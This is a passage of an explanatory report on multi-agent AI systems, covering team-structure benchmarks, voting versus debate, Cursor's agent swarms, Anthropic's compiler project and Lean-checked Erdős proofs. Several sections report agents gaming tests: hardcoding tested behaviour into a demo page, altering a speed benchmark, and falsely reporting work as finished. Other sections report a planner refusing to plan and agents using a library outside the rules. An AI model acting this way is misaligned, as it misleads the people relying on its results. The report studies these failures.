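|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (research for a junior financial analyst) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across web pages) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in the game Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
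| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34 | 35 | 28 |

On average across the six benchmarks, the single agent completed 45.5% of tasks, centralized teams 44% and independent teams 38%. Results varied by benchmark, with a gain of 28 percentage points on one and losses of up to 40 on another.

The financial questions divide naturally into separate tasks. In one example, a single agent searched for news of a merger, looked briefly at company filings and then went through other sources one after another without covering enough of them. In the centralized team, three agents separately researched the regulatory news, the filings and the effect on operations. None needed the others' results to begin, and the coordinator combined their findings.

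PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The team had one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages.

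A task can also seem divisible when it isn't. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a simulated Mars rover in which researchers split decisions among agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. A single model that saw the whole situation was faster, used fewer tokens and made slightly better decisions, though the difference in decisions was not statistically significant. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on software did worse than one alone.

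### When a single agent is already good enough

Across the 260 configurations, the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well the model did alone. Kim and colleagues estimate that once a single agent completes about 45% of a benchmark's tasks, adding agents is unlikely to improve the result. This makes sense because a team has less room to improve on a capable agent but still has the overhead of coordination.

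The preprint had already given the 45% figure, so the two added benchmarks test it. The rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each configuration had only 20 tasks, and luck in the single-agent score can make the rule look more accurate than it is. A model that does well alone by luck is more likely to score above the threshold, and its team is also more likely to look worse by comparison.

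The averages show exceptions on both sides of the 45% line. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored well below 45%, but adding a coordinator made the results worse. Decentralized teams raised completion on WorkBench from single agents' 63% to 66%. With three benchmarks on each side of the line, it is also hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from that of the type of task.

The published version is more cautious than the preprint, describing the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure rather than a universal principle of scaling. The preprint's formula explained 51% of the variation in performance on held-out configurations. With six benchmarks, the figure is 37%, or 41% when the formula uses a measure of model ability based on the tasks themselves. In both versions, the formula picks the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from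 benchmarks already used to fit it. The published version acknowledges that predicting success rates on an entirely new benchmark is difficult.

Kim and Liu (2026) concluded in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the preprint, that better models increase the need for multi-agent systems, provided the structure is right. The title of the published version suggests instead that better models can do without them. Both may be true, since a better model will score above 45% on today's tasks and its users will then give it harder ones.

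### What a central checker does

The preprint reported that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams hold this to 4.4 times because the coordinator reviews each result. According to the revised text, these figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The number of failed tasks increases only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and it could not increase 17-fold because single agents already fail on more than half of the tasks. In the revised analysis, this kind of amplification does not by itself significantly predict performance.

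The completion rates are better evidence for a checker. Centralized teams had higher rates than independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, by 6 to 11 percentage points. In a classification of errors, agents working alone forgot or ignored earlier information 16% to 25% of the time, compared with 8% under a coordinator. However, more structure did not bring more benefit. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12% compared with 2% for centralized teams.

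The independent teams combined several agents' work into one answer without comparing it or voting, so these results are not evidence against majority voting.

The comparison may also have favored the teams. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total token budgets. But on the original four benchmarks, centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% versus 46.6%) and had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. A single agent given that many tokens might have done better than the one in the table.

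### When each agent has part of the information

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) tested teams that had to communicate because each member held only a share of the data, whereas in the experiments above a single agent could have found everything it needed. Its 1,620 experiments combined 30 kinds of task, teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, three open models and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files).

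The tasks have three levels of dependence between agents. At the first level, each agent can summarize its own data and the summaries are then combined, as when finding the largest number in a list. At the second, agents mostly need results from their neighbours, as with a running total. At the third, any part of the answer may depend on data held by any agent, as when sorting a list. For comparison, a single agent did each task with all the data. The table gives success rates for GPT-OSS-120B as percentages, with the single agent first and the team second.

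| Agents in the team | Combining summaries | Passing results to neighbours | Everything depends on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 / 82 | 90 / 62 | 80 / 41 |
| 10 | 77 / 51 | 73 / 22 | 60 / 9 |
| 50 | 33 / 18 | 30 / 6 | 27 / 0 |
| 100 | 20 / 10 | 13 / 5 | 10 / 0 |

The single agent's scores fall too, because the researchers gave larger teams proportionally more data. The effect of teamwork is therefore the gap between the single agent's score and the team's within each cell. On the simplest tasks, a team of two loses 15% of the single agent's success rate and a team of 100 loses half. On the most interdependent tasks, a team of two already loses about half, and teams of 50 or more lose all of it. We would expect this pattern if Bostrom is right that large numbers of minds do badly on problems with many interdependent parts, although a sorting exercise is very different from the breakthroughs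 he had in mind.

The agents were fairly good at deciding whom to talk to. When looking for the largest number, teams of 20 sent nearly all their messages to one agent without being told to, which is close to the best arrangement. They did worse at using what they received. Of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined in detail, 37% included agents that answered too early. In one case, an agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after hearing from 28 others. In 30% of runs the agents did not agree on an answer, and in 29% an agent had all the data but made a mistake in the calculation. Some runs had more than one of these problems. On the hardest tasks, having a leader emerge did not help, because the leader had too much data to process.

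Two features of the test make teams look worse than they might in practice. The score is the share of agents that end with the right answer, whereas a user usually needs only one final answer. And the single agent always received the complete data, so the experiment does not cover cases where the data is too long for one model to read and a team may be the only option.

Agents may also fail to share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of agents had instructions to maximize their joint revenue and could help one another without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the communication and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while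 explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that were willing to cooperate but did it poorly.

### How large a team should be

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, June 2026) reported that performance rose and then fell as teams grew from one to eight copies of the same model. This pattern would be expected if the first few helpers are useful and later ones mostly add messages. Each copy had its own personality, beliefs and area of expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer.

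Teams of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got worse with every added agent. Some teams of larger models, with 70 or 72 billion, improved at first. Adding agents lengthens the conversation, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with meaningless filler that kept the length constant. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B then scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight, so length alone does not explain the decline.

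The evidence for a general law is weak. Each subject had 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. The claim also applies only to teams that Li and colleagues call "sufficiently driven", meaning that at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent. This excludes most teams that simply get worse as they grow. The philosophy questions didn't fit the pattern. One large model's scores on them fell and then partly recovered as agents joined, and in a debate format they fell from 94% with two agents to 87% with eight. There is firmer evidence that large teams can do much worse than a single agent on logical reasoning, where Llama-3.1-70B's score fell 27 percentage points between one agent and eight.

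The best team size also depends on the model and the team's structure. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models, the weaker model did best with seven agents, while the stronger one gained little from coordinated teams of more than five.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, report an optimum of about eight agents, but this is the team size that used the fewest tokens per agent. (The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argues that adding people to a project can slow it down.) The researchers had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell until the team had six to eight members and then rose, while the total number of tokens rose throughout.

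A project can cost more even when each agent uses fewer tokens. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 60,000 each, the average falls by 40% but the bill is almost five times as high. The measure also leaves out the quality of the software, as Wu and colleagues point out. Their result is therefore not evidence that eight agents build better software than one, or that the much larger teams run by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, are too large.

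### Debate, voting and shared mistakes

Debate is a popular way to combine agents' answers. Several agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise, and then a vote or a judge usually decides the final answer. Li and colleagues cite figures in which debate does slightly better than a single chain of reasoning. With Llama-3.1-70B, debate raised accuracy from 87% to 91% on grade-school mathematics and from 17% to 20% on a competition paper. The competition paper has 30 problems, so the second gain is one more correct answer. But a debate uses several times as much computation as a single chain, so a majority vote over the same number of answers is a fairer comparison.

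Smit and colleagues (2023) found that debate does not reliably beat a vote over one model's independent samples. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effects of voting and debate on seven benchmarks and found that voting accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to debate.

They also offer a theoretical explanation, in which discussion alone does not raise an agent's expected chance of being right. For example, if three of five agents have the right answer and each then adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member, three will still be right on average, but some groups will now have a wrong majority. A vote before the discussion would have given the right answer every time. Debate helps if correct arguments persuade more often than incorrect ones, which is plausible when a mistake is easy to see once someone points it out. When mistakes are harder to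 see, agents may just move towards whichever answer is stated more confidently.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how independent their opinions are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

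Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Under Condorcet's theorem, voting helps most when voters err independently, so a committee of the best available models may gain less from voting than we would expect from models built by different companies.

In the experiments on team structure, mixed teams did not do much better than teams made up only of the strong model. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of models on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized mixtures scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than the strong-model teams. Decentralized mixtures scored 2 points higher, and the researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger member.

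### A million steps without an error

The strongest result in favour of numbers comes from a system whose agents barely communicate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, November 2025) tested the system on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model.

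Each agent made a single move. It received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, and it returned its move and the new position. Several agents answered each step independently, and the system accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes ahead of every other answer. The system also threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that they were more likely to contain reasoning mistakes.

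It is easy to calculate why voting at each step works so well. Suppose an agent is right with probability p and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for a vote. The system accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right and wrong votes. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The odds that the vote picks the right answer are therefore

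(p / (1 − p))^k to 1

If each agent is right 99.8% of the time, a single agent making all 1,048,575 moves would make about 2,100 mistakes, and its chance of making none would be practically zero. If agents instead vote on each move until one option leads by three votes, the odds of choosing the correct move are about 124 million to 1. The chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is then about 99%, with just over three votes per move on average. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by another 499, so a task a hundred times longer would need a lead of only four votes for the same reliability.

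The steps must be short for voting to work. If each agent had to make 350 moves before a vote, the same 99.8% accuracy per move would give it only about an even chance of getting the whole batch right, and voting between two equally likely answers does not improve accuracy. Short steps also make answers easy to compare, since two agents either name the same move and position or they do not, whereas two drafts of a legal argument could agree in substance without sharing a sentence.

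It matters just as much that someone had already worked out how to divide the puzzle into moves, what information each move requires and which strategy leads to the solution. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, and here numbers do replace quality. In McFadyen and colleagues' terms, voting gave the small model very high reliability on steps already within its reach.

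Tower of Hanoi is as sequential as PlanCraft, where every team did worse than a single agent, but the extra agents were used differently. The PlanCraft teams split up a task that had no independent parts, whereas Meyerson and colleagues had several agents do the same small step and compared their answers. A sequential task can therefore benefit from more agents if each step is short and its answers are easy to compare.

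Meyerson and colleagues suggest that extreme decomposition could eventually handle problems on the scale of organizations and societies, as an alternative to relying on ever better models. Somebody would have to find a similar decomposition for such problems, and the right answer would have to be the most common one at every step. A single exception can ruin the whole chain. If agents choose the right answer at one step only 45% of the time and otherwise agree on a wrong one, a vote with a required lead of three will pick the wrong answer at that step in about 65% of runs, however reliable the other million steps are.

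## Software projects built by hundreds of agents

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the researchers divided the puzzle into single moves before any agent started. In a large software project, the agents have to divide the work themselves, and the parts they write separately have to work together. Two companies have described such projects in detail. Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser and later a database, and Anthropic had 16 agents build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Both companies sell the tools or models they were testing. The engineers who ran the projects also chose the tasks and wrote the case reports, though they were frank about what went wrong.

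### Planners and workers

Cursor started with agents of equal rank. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock kept two agents from writing to the file at once. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. A version without locks ran more smoothly, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

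Lin then tried putting one agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks, checking on workers, reviewing code and merging the results. It began to stop at random, refuse to plan and report that it had finished when it had not. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design that worked, which is a tree of agents. A planner at the top owns the whole project and writes no code. It divides the project into areas and gives each to another planner, which can divide its own area further. Workers at the bottom each do one task on their own copy of the code, without contacting other agents, and send back the result with notes on any problems.

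Lin also dropped the rule that every change had to be error-free. Under that rule, one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, errors appeared at a low, steady rate, and other agents soon fixed them.

The browser agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin said in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison, 2026). He gives no test score for the browser, so the best evidence of its quality comes from people who tried it. The programmer Simon Willison reports in a 2026 blog entry, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that the published code at first had no build instructions and was failing its own automatic checks. After Cursor fixed these problems, he found that the browser displayed pages legibly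 and mostly correctly, with obvious glitches. Cursor's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works" (quoted in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman, 2026).

The agents had switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, because their own version was unfinished. They had also used an existing library for part of the page layout, although the project was supposed to start from scratch. Lin blames his instructions for not specifying which libraries the agents could use.

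Days later, one developer and one agent produced a simpler browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust libraries. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, calls it a very solid basic renderer. The comparison is loose because the developer steered the agent throughout, whereas Cursor's agents ran without intervention and tried to implement more of a browser's functions. Still, the smaller project is a reason not to measure what the larger group achieved by its million lines of code.

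### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

Cursor measured success much better in its next project. The agents received the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and had to use the programming language Rust to write a database that did what the manual described. They had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the program itself or the internet. Cursor graded the result on sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents never learned that the suite existed, and people checked the code for cheating after each run.

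In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares an old coordination system with a redesigned one, using the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system's runs had passed 73% to 85% of the test suite, and the old system's had passed 11% to 77%. The new system did better with all four model combinations, and all four of its runs later reached 100%. The old system also reached 100% with one combination and 97% with another, so part of the improvement was in speed.

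The two systems differed more in how the agents worked, most clearly in the pair of runs where the model Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work. A commit is a saved change to the shared code, and a merge conflict arises when two agents change the same passage in incompatible ways.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
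| Most conflicts in a single file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the code | 54 | 9 |
| Share of the suite passed at four hours | None: Lin had paused the run | 80% |

The old run's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the database query language, because planners had unknowingly duplicated one another's work. Most of the run's activity was probably wasted. Commits fell about as steeply as conflicts in the new run, however, so each change was not necessarily much less likely to cause a conflict. The old run had roughly one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its early pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits and could have had as many as one conflict for every two commits.

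Lin changed many things between the two systems. Planners now had to make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and the code contained references to these documents that the compiler could check. When a file grew too large, the system blocked new changes to it until another agent had split it up. When two workers' changes conflicted, a third agent merged them. Lin had concluded in the browser project that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but he now writes that they are bad at it and usually overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

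The new system also had reviewers, some of which saw a worker's full record, some only its output and some only the finished code. Cursor tried running them on different models. No reviewer caught everything, but they missed different errors, which fits the earlier evidence that a second judge helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's. Reviewing also cost much less than the work under review. Lin suspects the reviewers contributed a great deal to the quality of the runs, but because they were added along with all the other changes, the experiment cannot show how much difference they made.

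### Where a strong model is needed

Two of the four combinations used one model for everything. The other two used a strong, expensive model as planner (Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or Fable 5) and Cursor's own cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker. All four scored similarly, but their costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. Lin gives enough detail to break down the costs of the cheapest and most expensive combinations.

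| | GPT-5.5 in both roles | Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 works |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $9,373 | $411 |
| The rest, mainly planning | $1,192 | $928 |
| Total | $10,565 | $1,339 |

About 97% of the saving came from the workers. They used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so their price has the largest effect on the total cost. Lin concludes that a large project needs a strong model only at a few points, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. Once a planner has turned an unclear goal into detailed instructions, a cheaper model can follow them.

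The results suggest that workers can be cheap models, but not that planners have to be strong ones, because every planner in the experiment was a frontier model. To test whether planners have to be strong, Cursor would need to run a weak planner with strong workers, or Composer in both roles. Lin says he would like to test every pairing.

The cost of a run also depends on how many tokens the planner and its workers use. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens as a planner that planning cost slightly less. The workers under it then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, possibly because shorter plans left them more to figure out, and the whole run cost substantially more.

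These results rest on very few runs. Lin describes one for each model combination and system, and repeated runs of the same system can differ by several points. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without pairing them with a cheaper model, but graded those runs only informally, so there is no firm score for Opus with Opus workers to compare with Opus with Composer workers. Cursor had planned to include GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it after its runs spiralled out of control, so the results come only from models that suited the existing prompts. The old system had already struggled with the task, so the choice of task probably favours the redesigned system.

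### Would one agent have done as well?

Cursor compared two swarms with each other but included no graded run by a single agent. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on smaller projects, both working alone and with the option of handing parts of the task to helpers. The helpers ran on the same model or on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench, in which an agent builds a complete program or library and hidden tests grade it. In NL2Repo the agent gets only a written specification, while in ProgramBench it can also run the original program.

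| | NL2Repo: tests passed | NL2Repo: cost | ProgramBench: tests passed | ProgramBench: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.7% | $3.02 | 76.2% | $5.69 |
| With cheaper helpers | 65.3% | $5.12 | 74.0% | $6.08 |
| With helpers on the same model | 70.6% | $11.56 | 77.4% | $18.32 |

Adding helper agents running on the same model raised the score by one to three points and more than tripled the cost. Two runs of the same set-up on one ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, so a gain this small can be detected only across many tasks. This variation between runs is also a reason not to conclude much from the 12-point spread among Cursor's new runs.

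Lyu and colleagues' result for cheaper helpers is compatible with Cursor's, although the two seem to conflict. In both studies, replacing expensive workers with cheap ones saved most of the money and lost little or no quality. Lyu and colleagues also graded a single agent working alone, which Cursor did not. On these tasks, the single agent scored higher than a strong agent with cheap helpers and cost less.

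Larger projects may favour teams more. These runs took less than an hour on average, whereas Cursor's agents worked for at least four hours. Lyu and colleagues also let both set-ups keep working for many hours on three hard tasks. At equal cost, the team finished ahead on two tasks, though clearly on only one, and behind on the third. On the task with the clear lead, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team divided its code among 22 files.

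Lin suspects that the tree helps mainly because each agent's context contains only what it needs, and that working in parallel matters less. The long runs partly support this. When Lyu and colleagues cleared a single agent's context every three hours and let it continue from its own code, it progressed faster at first than an agent that kept its old conversation. A new team that started from the same code and spent the same amount gained no more than this single agent.

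A single agent can also do some of the checking that a team does. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, helpers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points on average. Without helpers, adding one sentence that told the agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing its own raised the score by 6.7 points. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, helpers added only 2.8 points and the sentence added nothing.

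### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic's project, from February 2026, used far fewer agents and no planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions. The model use cost just under $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can compile a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

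The agents chose their own tasks and claimed them by writing a small file, much like the arrangement that had failed at Cursor. It worked here at first because hundreds of separate tests were failing, so each agent could pick a different one without a planner to assign it. Compiling Linux, however, was a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

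Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. His test program compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and further rounds could narrow it down. This let each agent look for a different fault in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another technique.

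So the extra agents became useful again only after a person found a way to divide the problem, and the division relied on a finished program that already did the job. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. The $20,000 does not include that labour. He also stresses that the verifier must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

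Carlini lists several defects:

- The compiler cannot produce compact enough code for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it calls on GCC for that stage.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, still had faults, and the demonstration used GCC's.
- It fails on some software projects.
- The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

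Carlini tried hard to fix several of these and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. He had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. Carlini does not say whether the earlier models had as many agents or as much money, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that a better model made the difference.

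### What passing the tests leaves unmeasured

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the compiler's code and describes it in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) as a competent textbook design with nothing new in it, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Several choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do badly on programs unlike its tests. He also thinks Claude drew heavily on GCC and LLVM code in its training data. Although the agents had no internet access, they were not working out how to build a compiler from scratch.

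*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows that coding agents can pass nearly every test without building the product they were asked for. The researchers asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table for web pages as a library that other programmers could reuse. The 222 tests ran on a small demonstration page, because a library does nothing until a page uses it. All 11 runs in which the agents used the tests while working passed at least 221 of them. But in seven of those runs, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. When the researchers disabled the column-resizing code in one of these libraries, the page still passed all 29 resizing tests. In another run, the agent reported that it had finished the library when it had not made one.

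Agents that never saw the tests passed only 148 to 189 of them, but they built real libraries. Cursor therefore took a sensible precaution by hiding its test suite, which makes its high scores more credible.

A hidden suite still covers only what its designers chose to include, and this leaves a wider gap than the incomplete tests that let wrong programs pass on small exercises. Sqllogictest checks whether a database returns the right results, so a program could pass all of it and still be slow, or lose data in a power cut. With Fable 5 as planner, both of Cursor's systems eventually passed the whole suite, the old one with 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one with 9,908. They got the same score, although the difference would matter to anyone who had to maintain the code. Lin published the code from one run and says it looks great at first glance, but Cursor had not analysed it more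 deeply.

Speed is easy to measure and also easy to get wrong. Luu, in *The benchmarkpocalypse*, left an agent running for a month to write a fast program for searching text, with instructions not to tailor it to the benchmark. The agent reported that its program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival. On a separate set of searches it was ten times slower, and some took too long to finish. Luu then found that the agent had changed how the benchmark ran, and that with this corrected the program was slower than the rival there too. In one later test it returned a count of matches without reading the text. (Luu wrote this up quickly and warns that the numbers may contain errors.)

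Tests that the agents write for themselves are weaker still, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and its tests. *Building SQLite with a small swarm* describes a hobby project in which Claude, Codex and Gemini agents wrote a SQLite-like database of about 19,000 lines. It passed all 282 of its AI-written tests, but its creator was so sure it would fail SQLite's official tests that he did not run them. A reader pointed out that a one-line query gave the wrong result. Joining a missing value to the word "hello" should give a missing value in SQL, but this database returned "NULLhello".

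## Attempts on open mathematical problems

A coding agent can pass every test without building what people asked for. This kind of failure is much less likely with a mathematical proof checker, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid, however many attempts a model makes.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author might define an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof then rearranges the sum of two such numbers, k + k and m + m, as (k + m) + (k + m), which fits the definition. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from definitions and theorems it has already accepted. Authors usually build on existing work. *Notes on Generative AI for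 Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Mathlib, a shared library of Lean proofs that covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics.

A model could try to cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, or by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* used a program called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator checks that the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, are identical to those in a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel in an environment the model cannot reach. A bug in Lean could still let a false proof through, but the organisers expect this to be exceedingly rare, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

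Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof was 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model that fails to submit a Lean proof may therefore have found a correct argument but reached its spending limit while translating it.

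People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, but they can do so without reading the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Liu reports that Alpöge released it as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Nobody can read a proof that long, but a sceptic needs only to run the checker and read the statement and its definitions. Understanding why the hypothesis is true would take a readable explanation.

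Lean cannot check whether a result is new or important, and both have mattered a great deal for AI solutions to Erdős's problems.

### One attempt at each of 68 problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and a human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models could prove or disprove a conjecture. They had mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, and they could delegate work to other instances of themselves, so even a single attempt could involve several agents.

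A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
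| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and was probably his oldest problem still open. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five at each, and all 172 failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

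### A better model or more attempts?

The extra attempts do not account for all of the rise from two solutions to five, because Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the benchmark run. That solution did not count towards the score because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. Epoch AI had metered Astra's spending at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, so unsuccessful attempts actually cost around $550 each before they stopped.

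By the counts in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Astra made about 120 further attempts at conjectures it had failed to solve the first time. Only two succeeded, on problems 548 and 571. These solutions cost roughly $90,000 or more each, compared with about $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run.

Those two successes may have had different causes. The proof of problem 548 cost $363, which was within the budget for a benchmark attempt, so a fresh start may have been enough. The proof of problem 571 cost $617, which was over that limit, so the larger budget probably helped.

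Astra might solve some of the 56 unsolved conjectures with more attempts. It tried each one about three times, and a conjecture that it can solve 20% of the time would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time. Repeated attempts also sometimes produced different arguments. On a first reading, Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and so did its four proofs of problem 126, although its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

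There is better evidence that the model mattered. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, so its benchmark score was not luck. GPT-5.6 Sol solved neither, although at about half the price per token it could use about twice as many tokens for the same $300.

But Sol had only one attempt at each conjecture, and Epoch AI reports repeated attempts only for Astra, so Sol might solve problem 74 once in three attempts or once in three thousand. The $220,000 would have paid for about ten attempts by Sol at every conjecture on the list, which would have tested directly whether more attempts by an older model can match one attempt by a newer one.

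By 29 October 2026, the *FrontierMath Erdős* web page listed 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures as solved. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. The rise from five to 17 in two months shows that many of the conjectures could be solved with existing methods or systems. But the solvers and their budgets differed, so the rise cannot be used to separate the effect of a better model from that of more attempts.

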